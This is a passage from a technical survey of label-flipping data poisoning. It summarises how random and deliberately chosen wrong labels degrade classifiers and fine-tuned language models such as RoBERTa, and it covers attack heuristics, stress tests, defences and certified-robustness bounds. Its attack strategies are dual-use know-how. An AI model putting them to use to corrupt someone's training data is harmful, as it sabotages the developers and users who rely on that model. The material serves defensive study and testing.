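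More recent networks still memorise wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses a trained network to estimate how many of its own training labels are wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 39.4% of the images, one network's estimate was 38.0% after two passes through the data and 24.5% after forty. The longer the network trained, the less it distinguished wrong labels from correct ones. With 60% random flips, retraining on repaired labels raised accuracy by 28 to 47 points, so flips at a rate well below the limit had lowered it by at least about that much. *TextTeacher* (2026) also reports a steady decline in accuracy for a modern image network trained from scratch on ImageNet with up to half of the labels wrong.

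### Pretrained models

Many developers now start with a model already trained on other data and use their own labels only to adapt it. Such a model can group similar inputs well before it is adapted, and an attacker who controls only the new labels cannot change that.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) adapted a pretrained language model with about 395 million parameters to tasks such as sending support messages to the right department. They used 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items, all written and labelled by a language model. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on only the counts of short word and letter sequences. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three older language models, GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, on classifying reviews as positive or negative.

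| Model | Points lost at η = 20% | Points lost at η = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and Misri's pretrained model | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Their logistic regression | 6.9 | 19.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 3.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 9.0 |

The steep losses in the review task at a flip rate of 40% are unsurprising, because with two classes that rate is close to the limit of 50%. The exact figures are uncertain. Llama-2-7B scored higher with 30% of labels flipped (95.1%) than with clean labels (94.1%), which can only be chance. At 10%, Khan and Misri measured a loss of 0.2 points, but their data are compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points.

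In their other runs, flipping 20% of the labels lowered performance by 5.6 points instead of 3.4 when the training set was half the size. When they changed each flipped label to the wrong answer that the model already rated most plausible, performance on the full set fell by 7.4 points. They estimated that the full set with 20% random flips was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples, or 39% of its size. The two-class formula gives 36%, but the match is partly luck, since most of the questions had three or more possible answers and the formula for those predicts a smaller reduction in effective size.

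Pretraining does not need labels. In *Pre-train to Gain* (2025), networks that first learned from unlabelled images were more accurate after training on noisy labels than networks that had not, and the gap widened as the noise increased. On a 100-class dataset in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images, this pretraining raised accuracy from 43.9% to 47.6%.

### Training methods that limit the damage

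Early stopping means ending training before the network memorises the wrong labels. The correct labels of similar emails push the model in the same direction, while random wrong labels push it in different directions, so the network tends to learn the common pattern before the individual errors. A developer can stop when accuracy on emails held back from training no longer improves. This can work even if the held-back labels contain random flips, because under Diochnos's formula such flips don't change the ranking of models on average. It fails when the flips are one-sided. If the attacker has relabelled half of the spam, a perfect filter and one that flags nothing each disagree with 25% of the labels, so their measured accuracy is the same.

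Noise-robust losses replace cross-entropy, the penalty that training usually tries to reduce. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It has no upper limit, so a flipped label adds a large penalty when the model is confident in the true label, and training pushes the model to memorise the flipped label. A noise-robust alternative is 1 minus that probability, which never exceeds 1. With two classes, the penalties for the two possible labels add up to 1, so flipping each label at random with probability η changes an average penalty of L to η + (1 − 2η)L. If η is below 1/2, the model with the lowest penalty on clean labels therefore also has the lowest on flipped ones. However, a model trained with this penalty learns slowly from examples it gets badly wrong, including difficult ones with correct labels.

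Other methods keep the usual penalty but adjust the weight of each example during training. *LiLAW* (2025) tested one on a pretrained image model with only the final layer trainable. The reweighting added 0.7 points at a flip rate of 20% and 3.2 points at 80%. Even without it, the model lost only four or five points at 40%.

Larger batches also help, because a network updates its parameters after each batch and the effects of random wrong labels cancel more completely in a larger one. Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy when training on digits with noisy labels improved as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256. When they simulated an unlimited batch, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy. Smaller update steps also worked better as the noise increased.

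Training fewer parameters is a less certain remedy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier research in which this made models more robust, but in its own test at a flip rate of 40%, GPT-2 reached 73.9% with fewer parameters trained and 75.5% with full training.

Early stopping and larger batches work because random errors contradict one another. The bounded penalty preserves the best model only if flips are equally likely in both directions. Neither condition holds when all flips go in one direction, and an attacker who chooses each flip can also break both conditions.

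## Estimating the damage from chosen flips

Random flips do limited damage because their effects partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose flips whose effects add up. In one set of experiments, choosing the flips raised the average loss of accuracy from about one percentage point to about eight at the same flip rate. The most damaging flips are hard to find, and those found by known search methods may do much less damage.

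### The attacker's problem

Suppose a training set has n examples with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and the attacker can flip at most L of them. Call the altered labels z₁, …, zₙ and the model that results from training on them f_z. The attacker's problem is to

choose z to maximise the error of f_z on new inputs, with zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most L examples.

Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level optimisation. At the outer level, the attacker picks labels to make the model's error as high as possible. The inner level is ordinary training, which fits the model to the resulting labels. To judge a set of flips, the attacker has to work out which model would result from training on the altered labels.

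Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) formulated the problem this way in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* and tried to solve a small case exactly. Choosing the best 20 labels out of 300 required checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. For the company with 50,000 emails, the number of ways to choose 2,500 labels has more than 4,300 digits.

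A cleverer exact method probably wouldn't help much. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) classes the problem as NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem is difficult because the effect of one flip depends on the others. In a group of 20 near-identical newsletters, flipping any one label changes nothing, but flipping eleven reverses the filter's answer. An attacker who ranked flips by their individual effects would see no reason to start on that group.

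NP-hardness gives a defender little protection, because an attacker only needs a set of flips that does enough damage, not the worst possible set. Researchers search for such sets with heuristics, which usually find a good solution but cannot guarantee the best one. The heuristics look for flips that reinforce each other. For example, a few wrong labels at each end of a straight boundary can pull the ends in opposite directions and tilt it. If the model can draw a curved boundary, a cluster of flips can bend it locally. In one test on artificial data, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert turned a straight boundary by almost 90 degrees.

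### The first experiments

The early work studied support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. A linear one draws a straight boundary, and one with a suitable kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples, can draw a curved one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) began this work with what they called a preliminary investigation, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. They showed that an attacker who controlled some of the training data could subvert the learning process, and they proposed correcting the kernel as a defence. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert later attacked a machine with this correction and found that it withstood random flips but still suffered badly from chosen ones.

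Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also compared their heuristic with simpler strategies on artificial data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels. A machine with a curved boundary had an error of 5.1% before any flips. Random flips raised this to 9.4%, flipping the examples farthest from the boundary raised it to 12.9%, and the heuristic raised it to 40.8%. They then used ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each. On many of these, flipping 20 labels raised the error of the curved-boundary machines to 50%, the same as guessing.

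In the later study by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 20 flips among 200 artificial examples raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. The researchers also tested four heuristics on samples of 500 examples from each of five real datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the heuristics brought the error close to 50% on most datasets. When the researchers instead flipped random labels, or those nearest to or farthest from the boundary, the error hardly reached 30%.

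Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested a linear classifier on tumour measurements, images of the digits 1 and 7, and emails. They trained it on 100 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten random samples. Flipping a chosen 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the tumours, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. In Ghosh and colleagues' email test, random flips at the same rate multiplied a support vector machine's error by only 1.6, although that model was trained on far more data.

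Multiples like these can make a moderate loss look enormous. If the company's filter started with an error rate of 5%, a factor of 4.5 would raise it to 22.5%, a loss of 17.5 percentage points in accuracy.

### Checking the two-for-one estimate

The result of flipping 20 of 200 labels fits the two-for-one estimate well, since flipping 10% of the labels should raise the error by 20 points and the measured increase was 19.25. The results on the five real datasets also roughly fit the estimate. Flipping 20% of the labels should raise the error by 40 points, enough to take a classifier from 10% error to 50%.

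A much cruder attack does nearly as well. Relabelling half of the spam as legitimate flips 25% of the labels and has the same effect. The heuristics needed a somewhat smaller share, and they did not make one class look oddly small, provided they flipped both classes about equally.

Some of the 2012 results exceed the estimate. Where the clean error was below 30%, an error of 50% after flipping 10% of the labels is a rise of more than two points per 1% flipped. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert suggest this happens because a flexible kernel places the training examples far apart in the space where the machine draws its boundary, so each label controls a large part of that boundary. The two-for-one estimate assumes that every region contains enough examples for a majority vote, and 200 examples may be too few for that.

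The excess should therefore shrink as the training set grows, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert observed this for curved boundaries, where the share of labels needed to reach a 50% error increased with the size of the training set. For straight boundaries the share stayed about the same, so the number of flips needed grew in proportion to the data. So the 2012 percentages for curved boundaries probably overstate the risk to a company with 50,000 emails, but the company cannot dismiss the percentages for straight boundaries just because its training set is larger.

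### Cost and knowledge

The training sets in these studies were small partly because the attacks required so much computation. Paudice and colleagues' method chooses one flip at a time and retrains the classifier for every candidate. Choosing 20 flips from 100 examples takes 1,810 training runs, and choosing 2,500 of the company's 50,000 labels would take about 122 million. Other methods save time by approximating how the model will respond.

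The attackers in these studies also had full, white-box knowledge, and Paudice and colleagues gave theirs a separate set of correctly labelled examples for measuring the damage. They call such assumptions unrealistic but useful for systems that need some assurance about their performance under attack. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work. They also assumed that every flip is equally risky for the attacker, although calling an obvious scam "legitimate" is surely riskier than mislabelling a borderline newsletter.

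A less informed attacker has to rely on a substitute for the real model, and some evidence suggests that chosen flips can still work despite this kind of mismatch. El-Kabid (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied training spread over many computers, where an attacker can choose new flips at every round. The optimised flips did more damage than random ones, and they also worked against two methods of combining the computers' updates that El-Kabid had not designed them for. The attacker has a larger advantage in that setting than in ordinary training, where the labels are fixed before training starts.

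### Neural networks and language models

In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) introduced FALFA, a faster heuristic for neural networks. They tested it on a small network with two hidden layers, using ten real tabular datasets with 455 to 1,600 training examples each. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the network's accuracy by 2.3 to 11.6 percentage points. The average loss was 7.6 points, compared with 0.98 for random flips.

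Choosing the flips made them almost eight times as harmful, but the average is still well under half of the 20-point maximum under the two-for-one estimate. Chang and colleagues also ran Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's heuristic against support vector machines with curved boundaries. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average loss was 7.4 points and the largest was 10.9. None of these machines came close to the collapse that the heuristic caused on many datasets in 2012. The larger training sets probably explain part of the difference. Chang and colleagues also tuned their machines' settings to each dataset, while the earlier study used one fixed setting throughout.

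With FALFA's chosen flips, the network's accuracy on clean test data fell while its accuracy on its own training labels stayed high. Random flips lowered both. On the hardest dataset, where training on clean labels gave a test accuracy of only about 66%, more chosen flips made the training labels easier to fit. Consistent wrong labels form a pattern that the network can learn, so a good fit to the training data doesn't show that the labels are correct.

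There is much less evidence for large networks. In their survey of poisoning in deep learning, Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can choose flips strategically. But to show the effect on deep networks, they cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues that used random wrong labels.

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) tested chosen flips on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they adapted to classify film reviews using 20,000 training examples. They flipped the labels of the reviews that had the most influence on a copy of the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.3% at a flip rate of 10%, to 86.1% at 25% and to 77.2% at 40%.

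The following table compares these results with those for smaller models. The last column can be set against the estimate of two points.

| Model and data | Training examples | Flip rate η | Accuracy lost, points | Points lost per 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved support vector machine, artificial data (2015) | 200 | 10% | 19.3 | 1.9 |
| Curved support vector machine, artificial data (2012) | 100 | 20% | 35.7 | 1.8 |
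| Linear support vector machine, artificial data (2012) | 100 | 20% | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Small network, average of ten tabular datasets | 455 to 1,600 | 10% | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 20,000 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 20,000 | 40% | 13.9 | 0.35 |

The attacks differed as much as the models did, so these results do not establish that large pretrained models resist chosen flips. Bal and colleagues ranked reviews by their individual influence, which does not ensure that the flips reinforce each other. Random flips at a rate of 40% reduced the performance of three other language models by 9 to 37 points on a similar task, so the ranking may have added little or nothing to the damage.

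Gupta and colleagues' subgroup attack suggests that a better choice of flips would do more damage. Flipping two thirds of one group's labels lowered a medium-sized language model's performance on that group by 82 points. If an attacker could repeat this across many groups, the model would lose about 1.2 points for each 1% of labels flipped, about fifteen times the rate for RoBERTa with 10% of labels flipped. An attacker might not find enough suitable groups, however, because the attack was less effective on the smallest groups tested.

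### Attacks that also craft the inputs

Attacks that design the inputs as well as the labels have had modest measured effects on neural networks, although each added example should be more harmful. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker first adds data and the learner then trains on the mixture. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports results for this attack when the added data amounted to 3% of the clean training set. On the MNIST digits, a small image network lost 1.11 points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 2.79. On CIFAR-10, a larger network, ResNet-18, lost 5.54 points.

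Overturning a majority takes about twice as many added examples as flipped labels, so each 1% of added data should lower a flexible model's accuracy by about one percentage point, rather than the two expected from flips. Adding simple mislabelled copies equal to 3% of the data should therefore lower accuracy by about three points. The attack did more damage than that on CIFAR-10 and less on the digits, so crafting the inputs gave no consistent advantage over the estimate for simple copies.

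Chang and colleagues found that the damage from an older injection attack on support vector machines also varied by dataset. Adding 10% poisoned data lowered performance by less than two points on seven of their ten datasets, but by 15.1 points on one, a larger drop than any flipping attack caused in the same tests.

Lu and colleagues studied why attacks on neural networks are so weak. They compared poisoning with overwriting a trained model's parameters directly, which is not a realistic attack but shows how much damage a given change could do. On the digits, poisoning moved the image network's parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, while a direct change of 50% lowered it by 24.8 points. Much worse models therefore exist within the same distance of the clean one, but training on the poisoned data did not reach them. Either the attacks are poorly optimised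 or some models cannot be produced with so little poison. Lu and colleagues derived a threshold for the amount of poison, below which no added data can produce a given model.

### Training against simulated flips

The main defence against chosen flips is to train the model on similar flips. FLORAL, by Bal and colleagues, does this with a support vector machine. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the examples that most influence the current decision boundary and flips the labels of a random selection of them. The machine then adjusts its boundary slightly to fit the altered labels. Because the flips keep changing, the final boundary should depend less on any small set of labels.

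To protect a language model, Bal and colleagues replaced its final classification step with FLORAL, which classified each review using numerical features computed by RoBERTa. They also trained an ordinary support vector machine on features of this kind. The table shows final accuracy on clean test labels.

| Flip rate η | RoBERTa alone | Ordinary support vector machine | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
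| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points, but an ordinary support vector machine accounts for 8.7 of them, so training against simulated flips contributed only about half a point. Bal and colleagues describe taking the features for both support vector machines from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. If that model was fine-tuned on clean labels, the features contained information that a real victim of the attack would not have, and both machines would look more robust than they are.

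The defence helped more on simpler data. With 25% of labels flipped in a task of telling the digit 1 from 7, FLORAL reached 83.0% accuracy and an ordinary support vector machine 74.1%. Bal and colleagues generated these flips with the same kind of attack that FLORAL simulates during training, which favours FLORAL. On artificial data, they also tried a heuristic from Xiao, Biggio and colleagues' study, and FLORAL reached 82.4% against the ordinary machine's 72.2% at the same flip rate. Without any attack, FLORAL's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ordinary machine's in all these tests.

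Even so, FLORAL lost about 16 points on the digits at a flip rate of 25%. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well against other attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defence could choose flips to counter it.

### Using chosen flips as a stress test

A defender can run these attacks on a private copy of the training data to learn how much damage a given number of flips can do. Suppose the spam company can tolerate a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. It flips 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the labels in separate copies, retrains the filter on each and measures accuracy against trusted labels. If the lowest accuracy is 93% with 2% of labels flipped and 89% with 5% (2,500 labels), then 2,500 flips are enough to do unacceptable damage, and any check on the labels must be able to detect fewer than that.

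The test should resemble the real pipeline as closely as possible. A small sample of the data can give misleading percentages, as the experiments with curved boundaries showed. If the company normally tunes its settings on part of the training data, it should tune them on the flipped labels too, because it would unknowingly do so in a real attack. It can also restrict the simulated attacker to the labels that one contractor or one group of users could reach. The test is worth running before an expensive training run because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a developer who discovers an attack from the trained model's poor test results has already paid for the computing.

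It is better to test several attacks than one, because no single method was best on every dataset in Xiao, Biggio and colleagues' tests. The heuristic that grew clusters of flips stood out for the damage it did on two real datasets, but quicker heuristics matched it on two others. The company should also include simple attacks, such as relabelling part of one class or whole groups of similar emails, because they take little compute and can do more damage than an elaborate search that goes wrong.

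However many attacks the company tries, the result is a lower bound on the worst case. Let D(S) be the accuracy lost when the attacker flips the set of labels S. The worst case for L flips is the largest value of D(S) over all sets of at most L labels, and a heuristic finds only one of those sets, Ŝ. Therefore

worst-case loss ≥ D(Ŝ).

The heuristic may miss the most damaging set of flips because there are too many sets to search, or because it maximises the wrong quantity. Most heuristics maximise the training penalty instead of the error, and Bal and colleagues point out that raising the penalty doesn't necessarily raise the error. In the company's test, a two-point drop at a flip rate of 2% shows that 1,000 flips can do at least that much damage, apart from chance variation in the measurement. It doesn't show that 1,000 flips are safe, since a different 1,000 might cause a six-point drop.

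A real attacker may still do less damage than the test, because the attacker has less data and knows less about the filter than the company does. The company can rely on this only while its data and the details of its filter stay secret.

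## Proving that a number of flips is too few, or enough

Only a proof can show that a number of flips is too few, because a better attack might succeed where one has failed. For example, an injection attack that added 3% more data lowered logistic regression's accuracy on the MNIST digits by 2.79 points. With the same amount of added data, a better method from Lu and colleagues lowered it by 22.97 points. A defender who had taken the earlier result as the worst case would have underestimated the damage by a factor of eight.

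### A limit on every learner

Some flip rates defeat every training method. Take two rules for sorting email, f and g, that disagree on a share 2η of all emails. Suppose that f is correct and the attacker flips the labels of a random half of the disputed emails. Now suppose instead that g is correct and the attacker again flips a random half. The flip rate is η either way, and either way half of the disputed labels follow f and half follow g. The two training sets look identical, so a learner must treat them identically. Whatever it answers on a disputed email is wrong in one of the two cases. Its expected errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least 2η, which means that

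the larger of the two expected errors ≥ η.

Suppose newsletters make up 10% of the spam company's email, and f calls them all spam while g calls them all legitimate. An attacker who flips 2,500 of the 5,000 newsletter labels leaves an even split. The split might look suspicious, but the company can't tell from it which half is wrong, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. A filter that tosses a coin for each newsletter has an expected error of 5%, whether f or g is correct. A filter that gives every newsletter the same answer has an error of either 10% or zero, depending on which is correct. To do better, the company needs information from outside the training labels, such as a few newsletters it has checked itself.

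The argument limits what a learner can guarantee. It doesn't show that 2,500 flips will take five points off every filter, because the company may know enough about email to exclude one of the two rules in advance.

Theorists have worked out such limits for attackers with different powers. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates two of the main results. Kearns and Li (1988) studied "malicious" errors, where the attacker controls each training example with independent probability η. The attacker can't choose which examples to control, but can replace them with anything, including different emails. Under mild conditions on the set of possible rules, the best error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η). The formula comes from the same kind of tie. If the rules disagree on a share *p* of emails, correctly labelled disputed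 emails make up a share (1 − η)*p* of the training set. The attacker can match them with wrongly labelled copies once η = (1 − η)*p*.

Bshouty and colleagues (2002) studied "nasty" noise, where the attacker sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt, about ηn out of n. The lowest error a deterministic rule can guarantee is then 2η. At η = 5%, the limits are 5.3% for malicious errors and 10% for nasty noise. At 20%, they are 25% and 40%. Both limits are higher than the coin-tossing filter's error because a deterministic rule has to give identical emails the same answer. Blanc and colleagues note that randomised rules can do better.

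The nasty limit applies directly to label flipping because flips alone can create the tie. It also matches the two-for-one estimate. The malicious limit doesn't apply to a contractor who labels a random fifth of the emails, because that contractor can't swap in different emails.

These limits are close to what learners can achieve, at least with unlimited computing time. A learner that tries every rule and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements has an error at most proportional to η against either attacker. That search usually takes far too long, but Blanc and colleagues proved that nasty noise is no harder than malicious noise for fast algorithms that must work on any distribution of inputs. A fast method that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with an error about η higher. When the distribution is fixed in advance,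 the tolerable rates for the two kinds of noise can differ by any factor, assuming that standard cryptography is possible.

### Models that too little poison cannot produce

A defender can also ask how much poison an attacker would need to produce one particular bad model. Lu and colleagues answered this for added data. During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, given by its gradient, and training can settle only where the pushes cancel. Write g(clean) for the average gradient of the clean data at the bad model, g(poison) for the average gradient of the poisoned points, and ε for the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker needs

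g(clean) + ε g(poison) = 0.

In logistic regression, let *s* be the score that the bad model gives to a point's recorded label. It is positive if the model agrees with the label, and it grows with distance from the boundary. Measured along the direction of the bad model's parameters, the point's gradient is −*s*/(1 + eˢ). Positive values oppose the bad model and negative values support it. The support never exceeds about 0.28, which a point reaches at a score of about 1.3. Points with lower scores lie too close to the boundary to have much leverage, while the model already fits points with higher scores so well that they hardly push at all. If the clean data oppose the bad model by an average of *c*, the attacker therefore needs

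ε ≥ τ = *c*/0.28.

Suppose a bad spam filter gets 80% of the clean emails right with a score of 2 and the other 20% wrong with a score of −2. The average opposition is 0.16, so τ is 0.58. If there are 50,000 clean emails, an attacker who can only add emails must add at least 29,000 to produce exactly this filter.

Flips need a different calculation because each one also removes a clean example that was opposing the bad model. Flipping a label turns the score *s* into −*s*, so by the gradient formula the opposition changes by exactly *s*. Each flipped email with a score of −2 therefore lowers the total by 2, and the attacker needs to flip at least 8.1% of the labels, or about 4,040. No fixed ceiling like 0.28 applies, but the attacker is limited to the emails already in the dataset. The two-for-one estimate for a 20-point loss is 10%, slightly above this minimum.

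Lu and colleagues also tested replacing clean images with poison instead of adding poison to them. With 3% poison, logistic regression lost 23.10 points when the poison replaced clean images and 22.97 when it was added. They removed the clean images at random, so choosing them carefully might have done more damage.

Lu and colleagues calculated their thresholds for realistic models with the two-class formula, because it predicted their results better. The reported τ was 1.15 to make a digit classifier 71 points less accurate, and 1.29 to make a CIFAR-10 image network 22 points less accurate. Both values mean more poisoned images than clean ones. The minimum they proved for ten classes is about four times smaller, or roughly 0.3 in both cases.

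More seriously, τ applies to one exact set of parameters, not to a level of accuracy. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier leaves its decisions unchanged but makes it less confident, and the clean data then push training away from those parameters less strongly. For the digit classifier, halving them reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54, and 3% poison then lowered accuracy by 44 points instead of 23. As the parameters shrink towards zero, so does τ. The threshold can therefore show that an attack cannot produce a particular bad model, but not that accuracy is safe. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a single extreme point can have as large an effect as the attacker likes.

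### Certificates from voting

A certificate avoids this problem by covering every set of flips up to some number. The simplest kind comes from a vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into *k* groups using only the inputs, so changing a label can't move an example to another group. It then trains one model on the labels of each group and predicts the most common answer among the *k* models.

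Suppose the company trains 1,000 filters, each on the labels of 50 emails. For a new email, 800 filters vote "spam" and 200 vote "legitimate". One flip affects one group, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 600 by two, because "spam" loses a vote and "legitimate" gains it. After 299 flips, the count is at worst 501 to 499, and "spam" still wins. After 300 it could be 500 to 500, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe against

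r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋ flips,

where the brackets mean rounding down and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The company can use this even if an attacker has already changed some of its labels. If it computes a certificate of 299 flips from the changed dataset, and the attacker changed no more than 299 labels, then the correct labels would have given the same prediction.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than *k*/2 flips. To certify 2,500 flips, or 5% of its labels, the company would need at least 5,000 filters with ten labels each. Levine and Feizi made small groups workable by first learning features from all the training images without using their labels. An attacker who only flips labels can't affect this step. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 44.5% when each model learned only from its own group. The table shows how many flips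 they could certify for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Training labels | Models | Certified flips | Share of labels | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 25 | 0.05% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 124 | 0.25% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 392 | 0.78% | 89.0% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 485 | 0.81% | 95.6% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 645 | 1.08% | 93.9% |
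| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 400 | 176 | 0.45% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by only about two percentage points when the number of models rises from 50 to 1,000. Training the 1,000 models takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to learn the features.

A specialised version of the method achieved a far stronger result than those in the table when telling the digit 1 from 7. It classified 95.5% of the test images correctly and certified every one of them against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels (46%). The two digits probably form separate groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which. That leaves two plausible rules, which disagree on every image, so an attacker would have to flip half of all labels to make both fit the labels equally well.

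Voting works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested it on Cora-ML, a network of research papers linked by citations. With 80 groups, accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40%. They raised it back to 70–80% by extending each model's few labels to linked papers and then adding the model's most confident predictions as labels. Each model still depended only on the labels in its own group, so the certificate remained valid, but 80 models can't certify more than 40 flips.

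### Certificates from random label noise

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates by adding label errors of their own. Imagine flipping each training label with probability *q*, training a model, and repeating this for every possible outcome of the random flips. The prediction is the answer that most of these models give, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Call the winner's share of this vote *p*. An attacker's flip has a limited effect because the noise might have flipped the same label anyway. For two classes, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the prediction can't change as long as the number of flips *r* satisfies

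r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With *q* at 40%, this certifies 19 flips when *p* is 99% and six when *p* is 90%. With *q* at 10%, it certifies none, even when *p* is 99%. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the models worse and reduces their agreement. On harder data, the best results came from very little noise. A slower calculation gives a tighter bound and certifies about twice as many flips.

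Training all these models would be impossible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them bound *p* with a formula instead of retraining. The certificates are therefore exact guarantees, with no sampling error, and take little more computation than ordinary predictions.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified half of the test images against 175 flips, fewer than half the number that voting later achieved. The results were better on a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. An attacker who could choose up to 23 flips for each test image could change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of them. When there was no attack, smoothing lowered accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 from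 99.1% to 94.5%. Accuracy fell much further with all ten digits, to below 60% according to Levine and Feizi.

### From single predictions to overall accuracy

Voting and smoothing both certify one prediction at a time, whereas an availability attack aims to lower overall accuracy. Researchers connect the two through certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate for at least *r* flips. No set of *r* flips can change any of those predictions, so accuracy on the test set can't fall below this share. For example, if the model classifies 900 of the company's 1,000 trusted test emails correctly, each with a lead of more than 200 votes, no 100 flips can push accuracy on the 1,000 emails below 90%.

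This minimum is often much too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of flips for every test input, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Suppose three filters vote on three emails, and exactly one filter is wrong about each email, a different one each time. Corrupting either of the filters that are right about an email could reverse its result, so the vote certifies none of the emails against a single flip. But each filter is already wrong about one email, so corrupting it can't change that email's result. At least one of the three emails is therefore still classified correctly after a single flip, although the certified accuracy is zero.

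The loss a certificate allows can be much larger than the loss estimated or measured. For CIFAR-10 with 392 flips, the voting certificate guarantees only 50% accuracy, which allows a loss of 39 points, while the two-for-one estimate is a loss of less than two points. Lu and colleagues attacked an ensemble of 3,000 logistic regressions on the digits with added data equal to 0.8% of the training set. The certificate covered only 49% of the test images, but the attack lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. A stronger attack might have done more damage, so the worst case lies between the certificate's bound and the attack's result.

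*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap for some very small problems. It relies on the result that an extremely wide neural network, trained with a suitable penalty, behaves like a support vector machine with a known kernel. The conditions that hold when training ends can then be written as equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each label. A solver searches for the flips that change the most test predictions at once, and if it finishes, the answer is exact.

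On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 training labels, one flip could change at most 13.6% of a standard graph network's test predictions, on average over five runs. The maximum was 44.4% for two flips and 53.2% for three. With four flips, checking each prediction separately certified none of them for any of the networks, but the joint calculation showed that any single attack would leave more than 40% of predictions unchanged. All these percentages describe whether predictions changed, regardless of whether they were correct.

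The method doesn't change the trained model, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Gosch and colleagues put its limit at 100 to 200 training labels. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but it holds with high probability for finite networks that are wide enough.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends the approach to images. For the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best comparable ensemble had dropped to zero. The paper also improves voting certificates by examining each model in the ensemble, since changing a model's vote may take more than one flip. The improvement shrinks as the groups get smaller and disappears with enough groups. Gosch and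 colleagues note that scaling up lowers clean accuracy and that the guarantees still assume infinite width.

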